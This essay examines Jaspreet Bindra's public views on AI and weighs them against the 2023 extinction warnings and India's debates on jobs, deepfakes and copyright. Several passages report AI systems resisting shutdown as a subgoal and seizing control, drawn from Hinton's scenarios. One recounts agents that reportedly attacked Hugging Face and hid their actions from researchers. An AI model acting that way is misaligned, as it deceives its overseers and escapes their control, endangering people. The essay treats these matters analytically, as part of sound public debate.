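# Jaspreet Bindra on existential risk from AI

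## Who Jaspreet Bindra is, and the dispute over AI and human extinction

Jaspreet Bindra is an Indian technology author, newspaper columnist and founder of AI&Beyond, a company that teaches people to use artificial intelligence. He has said a great deal in public about work, education and deepfakes (convincing fake video, images or audio of real people), but much less about existential risk from AI, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. That risk became widely debated in 2023, when well-known researchers called for a halt to the training of the most powerful systems and then ranked the danger with nuclear war.

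### Career and business interests

Bindra trained as a chemical engineer, took an MBA and made his career in large companies. He has been a general manager in the Tata Group, a member of the founding team of Baazee.com (later eBay India), regional director at Microsoft India, and group chief digital officer at the Mahindra Group, a large Indian conglomerate, according to *AI Literacy and the Future of Work in India* (Ranjan and Bindra, 2026), a podcast interview for the think tank Carnegie India. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, and the software company SAP named him their first "Digitalist of the Year" in 2017, according to his Ashoka University faculty profile, *Jaspreet Bindra*.

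His first book, *The Tech Whisperer* (2019), is a guide for business leaders to new technologies and to rebuilding a company around them. *Winning with AI* (2025), which he wrote with his business partner Anuj Magazine, argues for AI literacy, Bindra's term for a general ability to use and judge AI tools, as opposed to training in one product. Their literary agency, A Suitable Agency, also gives Magazine partial credit for the first book, but Ashoka and Carnegie India name only Bindra. The agency now represents the pair's next book, *Making the Horse Drink*. The title comes from Bindra's frequent complaint that companies have bought AI but cannot get their staff to use it.

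He also writes a fortnightly column on future technology for Mint, according to NIIT's *Speaker* page, and teaches entrepreneurship at Ashoka University as visiting faculty. He holds a master's degree in AI ethics and society from Cambridge, where he studied cultural attitudes to privacy. He comes to the extinction debate with some academic training in ethics and long experience of getting organisations to adopt technology, but he is not a researcher who builds or tests AI models.

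Bindra and Magazine launched AI&Beyond in September 2024. Their press release, The Week's *Introducing 'AI Beyond' Created to Spread AI Literacy Across Industries* (2024), lists the firm's services for companies, which include a boot camp on generative AI (software that produces text, images and other material on request), another on ethics, and workshops, webinars, executive briefings and consulting. A typical boot camp runs four or five hours, and the trainers fit it to the client, so a personnel manager at a cement company gets a different session from a bank employee. The firm and Ashoka University also created a three-day course for senior executives.

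The company's widest reach has come through the Indian government. *YUVA AI for ALL Course*, a page from the government's IndiaAI programme, names Bindra and Magazine as the course's creators. The course is free, takes a little over four hours and requires no technical background. Its six modules cover how AI works, its uses, its ethics and its future. In a press release of 13 January, *YUVA AI for All a significant step towards democratising access to AI* (2026), the Ministry of Electronics & IT reported that the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw had set a target of one million learners within a year for the literacy programme that includes the course. Bindra told Carnegie India that close to half a million people had registered by May, though he did not know how many had finished.

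Bindra earns his living by encouraging people to use AI. In the same interview, he said fear was the biggest barrier to adoption among educated people in companies, citing worries about deepfakes, lost data and environmental damage. Because he sells AI training, he has a commercial reason to want people to be calm about AI. That does not show that he is insincere or wrong, and his arguments still need an answer on their merits.

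### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published an open letter now known as the pause letter. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the signers wanted a pause that others could verify, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. Labs could keep improving their existing systems. During the pause, developers and academics would agree on safety rules for outside experts to audit, and governments would set up regulators, track the large data centres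 where companies train advanced models, and make someone liable for harm caused by AI.

The letter cited both near-term harms and the prospect of superintelligence. Near-term harms are those AI already causes or soon could, such as deepfakes, privacy breaches and unpaid use of creative work; the letter's own examples were mass misinformation and the automation of jobs. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, which might endanger civilisation as a whole.

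The first 1,100 or so signers included Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Staff at the Future of Life Institute had written the letter after consulting Bengio, fellow computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. The remaining signers saw it only when asked to sign, and not all of them agreed with every part, as the staff acknowledged in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). A signature is therefore poor evidence that a particular person expected extinction.

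People who had little else in common objected within days. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind most current AI), called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He pointed to useful applications in education, health care and food, and argued that a pause would work only if governments enforced it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought the letter added to the hype about AI. She saw the harms as concentrated power, oppression and damage to the information ecosystem and the environment. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a similar complaint and suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain. The letter also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", which made a pause difficult to put into practice. The institute later suggested a limit on the computing power used in a training run.

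No pause followed. A year later, when the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. But he could point to a burst of government activity: an executive order from President Biden telling developers to share safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since alarm over ChatGPT's successors was already spreading and the European law was in preparation before the letter appeared.

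### The extinction statement

The second warning was a one-sentence statement that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released it on 30 May 2023. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, along with Russell and the heads of three leading labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed.

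These names made it hard to dismiss the fear as one held only by outsiders. They also strengthened the suspicion Narayanan had voiced in March, because some of the signers were building the technology they described as a possible cause of extinction. The sentence included no limit on training, no deadline and no proposal for a regulator, so a lab could endorse it and carry on as before. Its main effect was to make extinction the explicit subject of the argument. About a week later, Ng replied in a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk?*, that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction.

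### What Geoffrey Hinton fears

Hinton has become the best-known of those worried about AI. He helped develop neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units, and later won a Nobel Prize. In 2023 he resigned from Google to speak freely about the dangers. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter than*, explained what had changed his mind. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Hinton estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had at most one trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He inferred that the machines might have a better way of learning than people do. They could also share what they learned with copies of themselves almost instantly. In those first interviews he also worried a good deal about people misusing AI in elections and war.

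His later warnings focused more on what AI systems might do without a malicious user. In September 2026 he gave the example of a system told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the simplest method is to get rid of people. A much cleverer one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide for their own benefit, but it might still take control away from them "because that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). The danger lies in subgoals, the intermediate aims a system works out for itself to reach the goal it was given. Staying in operation is one, since a system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off.

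In April 2025 Hinton put the chance that AI would take over at 10 to 20 per cent, which he called a "wild guess" (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). News reports often give the same range as his estimate of extinction, which is a narrower outcome, since people could lose control and survive. His latest dated estimate of extinction comes from a BBC interview on 9 September 2026, in which he said that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable and that nobody really knew how to work it out (凤凰网科技, 2026, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听*, a Chinese news article). He was more definite about timing, saying that he had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away and now thought it might be ten or fewer.

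Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, objected that month that the 10 to 20 per cent figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Huang is right that the figure is not based on measurement. The bus comparison still holds if the true chance is not tiny, but Hinton's opponents dispute that condition.

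### The case on each side

The argument for taking extinction seriously starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many companies are trying to build. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, though definitions vary; the Future of Life Institute sets the bar at humanity's best. Developers train modern systems rather than writing their aims line by line, and training may leave a system with aims they did not intend. While the system is weaker than its makers, they can notice the mistake and correct it. Once it can out-plan them, it has a reason to prevent the correction, even if it doesn't hate people, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more control and without interference. Hinton argues that there may be no second attempt. He also cites an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks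 on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, the agents worked together and hid what they had done from researchers. People had set them the task of exploiting a software flaw. The episode is evidence that agents can deceive and escape limits in pursuit of a goal, but it does not come close to showing that they could defeat humanity.

Sceptics ask how a capable AI system would come to cause human extinction. Being good at intellectual work does not by itself give a system factories, armies or the wish to survive, and engineers can test, restrict and withdraw it as they do with other dangerous machines. On this view, the systems in the extinction scenario are either remote or controllable. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warn in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that concentrating on a distant extinction may keep societies from dealing with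 the disruption AI is causing now. In 2023 Narayanan gave an example of ordinary error, in which a language model connected to the internet makes a mistake and someone loses money or gets hurt. When The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no, though five people are too few to show how common that view is.

The sceptics' claim that such systems are remote has held up worse than their other claims. Agents that talk to one another and evade their restrictions sounded like science fiction in 2023, as Hinton likes to point out, but by 2026 they were in the news. The claim that engineers can keep control is still unsettled, and much depends on it. Work on extinction need not distract from present harms. The Future of Life Institute says that it works on both, and an outside audit of a powerful model could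 detect a tendency to give dangerous medical advice as well as a tendency to deceive. But attention and political time are limited, and a government that spends a year on extinction may well delay its deepfake law.

The usual labels oversimplify the dispute. "Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive word for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity, but it doesn't fit Hinton neatly, because he also expects large benefits in medicine. An AI optimist expects the benefits to far exceed the harms and thinks the harms are manageable. Ng fits that description reasonably well, but Bender, who also rejects the emphasis on all-powerful machines, does not. Someone who talks mainly about present harms may therefore be an optimist, a severe critic of the industry, or someone who has not addressed extinction.

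### Slowing AI in late 2026

Calls for a pause continued after the 2023 letter. According to *Pause before you leap* (2026), a feature in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine *Shaastra*, a Dutch engineer began organising the PauseAI campaign online at about the time of the letter, and it has chapters in 15 countries. Its detractors dismiss its fears as paranoia, according to the same feature. In July 2026 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments and companies together delay superintelligence until 2040 to allow time for safety work.

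Some of the companies have also changed their position, at least in what they say. By late September 2026, OpenAI and SpaceX had backed a call from their rival Anthropic to slow the development of the most advanced models. Hinton thought this was better than nothing but not enough. He wanted governments to require tests by independent evaluators, and he compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

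On 13 October 2026 he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures. This request is more specific than the March 2023 one, and it concerns a danger that had already produced incidents. It may also be easier for opponents to accept. Huang, who regards Hinton's predictions as worthless, had said in September that a lab without control of its AI should not release it.

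## What Bindra says about extinction warnings and AGI

Bindra has discussed human extinction in public at least once, but the written record does not include his answer. No statement by him is readily available on the pause letter, Hinton, AGI, OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 (when the directors fired Sam Altman and took him back within days), or the dispute between doomers and AI optimists. He may still have commented on them, since he writes a column every fortnight. His closest statements are about whether AI will replace people and about the good and bad sides of powerful technologies.

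### The podcast and the Dataquest interview

*In conversation with Jaspreet Bindra* summarises an episode of Techcetra, a technology podcast from Mint. Bindra and Mint's Shouvik Das discussed being a student late in a career, whether generative AI could serve as a public good, and "if he thinks that AI will one day kill us all". The summary is undated and does not include his answer to that question, so the recording would be needed to establish what he said. The summary's writer thought the main takeaway was his idea of what work now means.

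In November 2023, about six months after the extinction statement, the Indian computer trade magazine Dataquest interviewed Bindra for its fortieth-anniversary series. In *JanAI, NOT GenAI*, Pratima H (2023) introduced him as someone who had urged every company to become a technology company before the pandemic forced them to, and who expected far more change to come. JanAI is Bindra's name for AI made available to the Indian public, from "janata", the people. The introduction is about business and does not mention extinction or AGI.

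### Agents and control

Bindra came closer to the subject in a three-part Mint series of twelve predictions about AI, which finished in January 2025. The first eight covered the arrival of agents and the relationship between people and AI. On the social network Bluesky, Bindra (2025) described agents as applications "given 'agency' by us", which would carry out tasks for people as well as advise them. He expected agents to "upend our world".

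Agents matter to the extinction debate because a program that only answers questions needs a person to act on the answer, whereas an agent can run code or spend money itself. Bindra's phrase implies that people decide whether to delegate. Pessimists would agree that people hand over the agency, but they doubt that people could take it back from a system that plans better than they do. Bindra did not address that doubt in his posts. Most of his other posts from late November 2024 to late April 2025 are about jobs, marketing, new products and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and he does not mention extinction in any of them.

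The last part of the series, *The ethics of AI will prove more important than the technology* (Bindra, 2025), appeared on 17 January. A line below the headline calls AI a possible future of humanity and adds that "we must not let it slip out of our control". This is the most alarmed sentence to appear with Bindra's name, but he may not have written it, since newspaper editors often write such lines. Bindra opens the article itself on a quite different subject, predicting that people will search the web by chatting with an AI system instead of scanning Google's list of links. He thought this change was irreversible, even though chat search would never be as accurate.

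The line is also ambiguous. Losing control of AI may mean that a system escapes its makers, or that a few companies make decisions that belong to the public. The pause letter raised both worries, and Fortune (2023) reported that it objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Without a matching passage in Bindra's own text, the line is not good evidence that he fears either.

### "The age of humans"

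Bindra's clearest statement on AI and the human future is *Being AI in the age of humans*, a Mint column of 11 April 2025 (Bindra, 2025). He questioned the common idea that an "age of AI" has begun in which people must struggle to stay relevant. He admitted that he had helped spread this idea by arguing that people would need to rediscover curiosity, passion and connection as AI grew more powerful. He still believed that, but he now thought the larger story might be the wrong way round. He wrote that people create the models, find meaning, draft the regulations and live with the consequences of their mistakes, and that "AI does none of this independently." In his view, anyone who imagines AI replacing humanity misunderstands both technology and human adaptability.

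The column is about whether people will remain relevant in the economy. It does not dismiss the extinction scenario, though a quick reader could take it that way. Bindra's claim about what AI cannot do on its own covers only particular activities, and a system could leave all of them to people and still cause great damage.

His two reasons are also weaker against extinction than against unemployment. Adaptability helps people who lose a job or see a profession shrink, but it is no help after a disaster that leaves no survivors. His other reason, that people create the models, may not stay true. Leading AI companies expect their models to design better successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport considers this a fantasy that Silicon Valley has recycled since the 1960s. If Newport is wrong, people might still start the process without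 understanding or directing much of what followed.

The line under the column's headline, which may again be an editor's, is about how AI can learn to thrive among people "on our terms". Hinton wants something similar. He has proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts", so that they care more about people than about themselves, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our*. In Bindra's column, people can set the terms, but Hinton thinks a sufficiently powerful system will keep to them only if it wants to.

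### The dual-nature argument

Bindra made his broadest remark about the dangers of AI in the Carnegie India interview of May 2026. In his final question, the host, Adarsh Ranjan, asked whether AI literacy would help with two ethical problems, deepfakes and copyright. Bindra first said that ethics was "a real concern" in AI, as it had been with every technology, and that "[e]very powerful general-purpose technology is dual in nature." A general-purpose technology is one that changes most of the economy, as electricity did. He said experience had repeatedly shown that such technologies bring destructive things along with the good. He then discussed Indian attitudes, deepfakes and copyright.

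Neither Bindra nor Ranjan mentioned extinction or AGI in the interview. Bindra used the phrase "existential threat" about consulting firms, but immediately softened it to a disruption of their business model. He did not include extinction when he listed the fears that keep educated people from using AI, which may reflect what his clients tell him. The omission is weak evidence of his own opinion, because Ranjan never asked for it. Later in the same answer, Bindra said that technology was going to "win" and that he did not know how to stop it, but he was talking about copyright, so the comment is not evidence of his view on pausing AI.

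The dual-nature remark is still worth testing because many people reason about AI this way. Taken literally, it is compatible with extinction, since "destructive things" has no upper limit. Hinton, who also expects benefits from AI, could agree with it. The remark is reassuring only if one also assumes that societies can survive and repair the damage a new technology does. Bindra did not state that assumption. He came closest when discussing jobs, where he argued that computers had put India's stenographers out of work and then given the country its software industry.

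The history of electricity and computing supports the second premise, though less firmly than it seems to. Only a civilisation that has survived its technologies can look back on them, so people would find a perfect record of survival whether the risks had been small or large. The more serious difficulty is that AI may not be comparable to electricity.

### The pessimists' reply

Earlier technologies did not act on goals of their own. A power station can fail, and a government can use electricity to torture people, but electricity does not try to keep flowing after an engineer switches it off. Hinton's fear that an AI system will seek control as a subgoal depends on this difference. He said, in remarks reported by the Ottawa Business Journal, that if things much more intelligent than people want control, they will get it.

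The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has worked on this problem for two decades, is more certain than Hinton of a bad outcome. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its research scientists believe that smarter-than-human AI will bring an unprecedented catastrophe if it is developed this decade. They could not rule out such a system arriving within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still twenty years away.

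If the pessimists are right, the good and bad sides of AI are harder to separate than the idea of a dual nature suggests. With most technologies, people can allow good uses and punish bad ones. Bindra takes this approach to deepfakes, which he calls a "known evil" that needs its own law. But in Hinton's carbon dioxide example, the harm follows from a good instruction, so there is no misuse to punish. Governments also cannot wait for extinction to become a known evil before they legislate, so they would have to act on warning signs, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

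### The optimists' answer

The best-developed defence of the comparison with electricity comes from Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist and Narayanan's co-author, who calls AI a "normal technology". In a July 2025 podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, the parent body of Carnegie India, he rejected the ideas that superintelligence is imminent and that AI is a passing fad. He expects AI to change industries gradually, as electricity and the internet did, at a pace that depends on organisations and economics as well as on what the technology can do. He gave the example of radiologists, who are still in demand. He doubted *AI 2027*, a scenario that warns of a catastrophe caused by AGI, because he thought that current systems were not on track for general intelligence and that even a capable system would have real-world power only if people and institutions chose to give it some.

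His second reason is the better answer to Hinton, because it would hold even if AGI arrived soon. Bindra's experience gives it some support. He told Carnegie India that adoption in the companies he visits was still "abysmally low" more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. If firms are slow to use AI even for drafting reports, they will presumably also be slow to let it run factories, which leaves time to find faults.

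But Bindra also said that he hardly knew a good software engineer who did not use AI tools. Recursive self-improvement would begin in software, so the delay Kapoor counts on is weakest where pessimists worry most. A cautious bank in Mumbai does not slow an AI laboratory that gives its agents access to its own computers. Bindra's business is to help companies overcome their hesitation to use AI. That work may be worthwhile, and teaching people to use AI safely could prevent some accidents, but it gradually weakens one of the protections Kapoor relies on.

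Newport is blunter. On 9 September 2026, several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The next day, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) replied that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. He added that any such machine is many key innovations away. If nobody knows how to build one, it is hard to see how he can be confident about how many innovations it would take. His argument is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it does not show that there is plenty of time.

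Other optimists object to the debate itself. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that stoking existential fear had "served as a distraction", though he said he welcomed the disagreement. Gomez, like Bindra, makes his living from companies that adopt AI. Bindra did not make Gomez's argument in the Carnegie interview or in the opening of his April 2025 column, though his emphasis on present harms might suggest that he agrees with it.

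Kapoor and Newport may turn out to be right about AI, but the dual-nature remark does not show that they are. It describes human misuse well, and much of the harm from AI so far has come from misuse. The two sides dispute whether AI will remain a tool like electricity, and the history of electricity cannot settle that question.

### A more alarmed article in Mint

Mint had already published a much darker view in May 2023, in an opinion piece by V. Anantha Nageswaran, then chief economic adviser to the Indian government, and Aparajita Tripathi on AI's effects on creativity and decision-making. Even so, they thought at the time that humans were survivors and would probably outlive the predicted doomsday, a confidence similar to Bindra's faith in adaptability.

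The film *Oppenheimer* led Nageswaran and Tripathi (2023) to look again at the risk of extinction from AI. Its director, Christopher Nolan, had said that AI experts saw their own work as an Oppenheimer moment, and the two writers compared the physicist's mixed feelings about the atomic bomb with those of people who promote AI. In *Artificial vs human intelligence*, published that August, they argued that extinction deserves serious attention even if the optimists are right that it is unlikely. They relied on expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has an expected loss of eight million lives.

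This reasoning is compatible with Bindra's. Someone may believe that AI has a good side and a bad side, think extinction improbable, and still want to spend a good deal on preventing it. But nobody can reliably estimate the probability, and the same multiplication can make almost any imagined catastrophe look urgent. The reasoning also doesn't settle what to do, since a long pause would do harm of its own if it delayed new medicines.

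## The harms Bindra puts first, and what he tells Indian audiences

Bindra discusses work, deepfakes and copyright most fully in a podcast he recorded with Ranjan for Carnegie India, which released it on 26 May 2026. The transcript is machine-generated and Carnegie warns that it may contain errors, so quotations from it are approximate.

### Jobs

Bindra expects AI to destroy some jobs and create many others, with a "rupture" along the way. He thinks office work will change first, because AI is a "cognitive technology", and that robots may later change manual work too. But he prefers to call the process job transformation rather than job destruction.

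His precedent is the arrival of the personal computer in India. He recalled that people protested in the streets against computers and calculators, and that governments looked for ways to protect livelihoods. Stenographers lost their work, but the country gained an IT industry with more jobs, which were better paid and more fulfilling. He concluded that trying to save particular jobs is futile and that policy should help the people who hold them. He quoted a Swede, perhaps a minister or a union worker: "We don't protect jobs, we protect workers." This was probably Ylva Johansson, who said much the same as Sweden's employment minister in 2017. Sweden backs the principle with unemployment insurance and with employer-funded job-security councils. Bindra would leave more to the workers, who would re-equip themselves through AI literacy.

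One objection is that AI may do the new jobs as well. When computers took over typing and filing, the new industry still needed people to write programs, which AI can also do. If AI can learn a new job as fast as a laid-off clerk can, and do it for less, retraining only postpones the loss. The objection is strongest if AGI arrives, since it could do most of the new office jobs too. Bindra's optimism about work therefore depends on AI continuing to leave valuable tasks to people, an assumption he did not defend in the interview. Mohit Joshi, chief executive of the IT company Tech Mahindra, shares that assumption and told Fortune (2026) that "the demand for human labor will not go away".

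Indian IT is a fair test of the argument because it is Bindra's own example. The five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of the five, lowered the 2025 figure by laying off nearly 20,000 people, which makes the 2026 figure look better by comparison. The five employ more than a million people, and one analyst expected their growth for the full year to be the lowest in a decade. The staffing firm Xpheno found that headcount fell 3 per cent in 2026, according to an October report in Mathrubhumi, a Malayalam-language newspaper. Xpheno looked at IT and engineering staff, which may explain part of the difference.

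The totals don't show the change in who gets hired. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that AI was reducing routine work in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. In those roles, companies were laying off more people with five to twelve years' experience than they were replacing. Hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialist engineering was growing by about 16 per cent a year, while IT hiring overall had fallen by 3 per cent. This resembles the transformation Bindra describes. But Sharma added that people losing the old jobs may not have the skills for the new ones, and a manual tester needs much more than a five-hour boot camp to become a security engineer.

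The outlook for beginners is also mixed. New graduates made up most of the five companies' net growth, yet CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) reported that the biggest firms were hiring far fewer of them than before. Industry experts feared a shortage of experienced staff later.

Clients also want steep price cuts, and the outsourcing companies increasingly charge for results instead of hours worked, according to Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026). A company that no longer sells hours has less reason to add people. The same companies report fast-growing AI revenue but only modest growth overall, and Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) asks whether AI is creating new demand or taking revenue from older services. The rating agency Crisil expects little net hiring this financial year or next, according to Sangeetha G's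 *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026). Employment has not collapsed, but nothing on the scale of the industry that followed the personal computer has appeared. That industry took decades to grow, so Bindra could still be right.

### Deepfakes and the 2024 election

Bindra calls deepfakes a "known evil" that nobody defends, but he thinks people sometimes exaggerate their effect. India's 2024 general election brought "a volley of deepfakes", he said, but multiple surveys afterwards found that they had not really changed voters' minds. He credited human judgement, though he allowed that the fakes might not be convincing enough yet.

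He did not name the surveys, and surveys are weak evidence here because voters who believed a fake may not know it was one, and few people like to admit they were fooled. For a 2024 article in Nature, *How prevalent is AI misinformation?*, the researchers Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard examined viral WhatsApp messages from users in Uttar Pradesh, mostly from before the election, and found AI-generated material in about 1 per cent. This supports Bindra's view that the alarm was excessive, but the reason may be that voters saw few deepfakes, not that they saw many and judged them well. If so, the 2024 result offers little reassurance about later elections, because realistic fakes have become cheaper and easier to make.

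The harm also goes beyond votes. Putting a woman's face into a pornographic video humiliates her even if every viewer knows it is fake, so good judgement does not help her.

### India's rules on deepfakes

Bindra wants strong regulation, public education modelled on anti-smoking campaigns, and technology to detect fakes, although he expects detection to always be catching up with the fakes. He told Ranjan that India had neither the regulation nor the education. He said he believed the authorities used the Copyright Act to punish deepfakes, but stressed that he was not a lawyer.

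His account of regulation was out of date, or at least incomplete. New rules had taken effect on 20 February 2026, three months before the podcast appeared. They cover synthetic audio and video that viewers could mistake for a real person or event, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. Platforms must remove unlawful material within three hours of an order from a court or the government, and within two hours of a complaint about nudity, impersonation or a doctored image. Large social networks must ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer and label the post if it is.

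Companies that offer tools for making synthetic media must also try to prevent illegal output, such as intimate images made without consent, and embed permanent markers that trace lawful output to its source, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

The Copyright Act was not the main legal tool against deepfakes before the new rules either. In a statement to Parliament that appears to predate them, a minister listed provisions on identity theft, impersonation, privacy and obscenity in the Information Technology Act, along with the data protection law and the criminal code. The list, as reported in Digital Terminal's *India’s Cyber Defences Ready to Counter Deepfakes and Digital Threats*, does not include the Copyright Act.

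Still, Bindra has a point, because the February rules mostly place duties on platforms and toolmakers, while the person who makes a malicious deepfake still faces charges under laws written for older crimes. He asked for "exemplary regulation" of deepfakes, which suggests he wants something tougher. In August a member of parliament from the governing party proposed penalties for misusing deepfakes, according to Hindustan Times' *BJP MP to propose bills seeking age checks for children* (2026), but bills from individual members very rarely become law in India. A three-hour deadline may also lead platforms to remove satire or genuine footage in their hurry to take down fakes.

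His complaint about education holds up better. By July 2026 the government had run 6,650 cybersecurity workshops for more than 1.1 million people and approved 13 projects on deepfake detection, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026). The workshops have reached less than 0.1 per cent of the population.

### Known evils and harms still to come

Bindra prefers rules for particular harms over what he calls an "omnibus law around AI". He thinks a law that tries to capture everything "will never be possible". For several years the Indian government did roughly this, adding rules under existing statutes when a problem appeared.

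Officials have since moved towards a broader law. A month before the podcast, a new government body was preparing to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including the developers of large language models (Aryan (2026), *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). In July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said that existing law had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes but that new threats might need a new law (Kumar (2026), *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. In December it was late, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times (2026), *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*). The delay partly supports Bindra, because a general law is hard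 to write while the technology is changing fast. But it also shows the weakness of a list of known evils, since the next model can create harms that are not on it.

Deepfakes suit Bindra's method because there are victims to hear from and material to define. Legislators can't draft a law on loss of control in the same way, but they can describe the harm before it happens and regulate conduct that might lead to it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does this for developers of the most powerful models. It defines catastrophic risk to include an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage, when a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, acts criminally without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control. Large developers must publish their plans for managing such risks and report critical safety incidents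 to the state, normally within 15 days.

SB 53 applies to a small number of companies and doesn't cover election deepfakes or unpaid artists, so Bindra could support a law like it and still object to an omnibus act. He would only have to accept that the "evil" need not be known from experience. The California law is also fairly weak, since it relies on disclosure and lets each company write its own plan. It would give the state early warning of some failures, but if a system did escape control, a report within 15 days might be useless.

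### Copyright

Bindra describes deepfakes as a problem for society and copyright as partly an economic problem, in which AI companies take people's work and threaten their livelihoods. He expects a "halfway solution" that satisfies neither side, with large AI labs sharing revenue with big content creators and AI systems increasingly citing their sources. He compared this with a doctoral thesis, which builds on a hundred earlier papers but acknowledges them.

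The comparison works better for scholars than for artists. A citation helps a researcher's career, but it does not pay an illustrator whose style a model has learned to imitate. A chatbot that links to a web page it has just consulted still gives no credit to the millions of works used in its training. Revenue sharing would pay creators, but Bindra expects the deals to go to big ones, who have lawyers and something to bargain with. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a wider scheme that would let AI developers train on copyrighted works without asking but require them to pay royalties. That might reach the smaller writers and musicians whom private deals leave out.

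### Are Indians unusually optimistic?

Bindra told Ranjan that "survey after survey" puts India at or near the top for optimism about AI, with Europe, Australia and the United States near the bottom. His main explanation was that Indians "have a lot less to lose". He also mentioned India's younger population and its familiarity with digital public services. He said the same surveys show that Indians are the least concerned about AI ethics.

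The broad contrast is real. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, using a poll by Ipsos, reported that 83 per cent of people in China, 80 per cent in Indonesia and 77 per cent in Thailand thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. India was on the optimistic side but not among the leaders. Having less to lose may be part of the reason, but it cannot be the whole reason. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a study of 25 countries, the Pew Research Center found that only 16 per cent of people in South Korea, a rich country, were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50 per cent of Americans.

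The claim about ethics is harder to test, because "ethics" covers everything from privacy to bias. Pew found that 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in the study. People who expect the government to deal with a danger may look unconcerned even if they care about it. Indians may also know little about the danger, since only 14 per cent told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. Bindra guesses that more than 80 per cent of the population does not know that generative AI exists. If he is even roughly right, the optimism he describes belongs mainly to the minority who have heard of it.

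### Fear, AI literacy and JanAI

Bindra distinguishes this large, unaware public from the educated people he meets in companies. He thinks the second group's problem is mostly psychological and that fear holds them back most. In his view, the hype overwhelms them, bad news reaches them faster than good, and they judge AI by free versions that make more mistakes.

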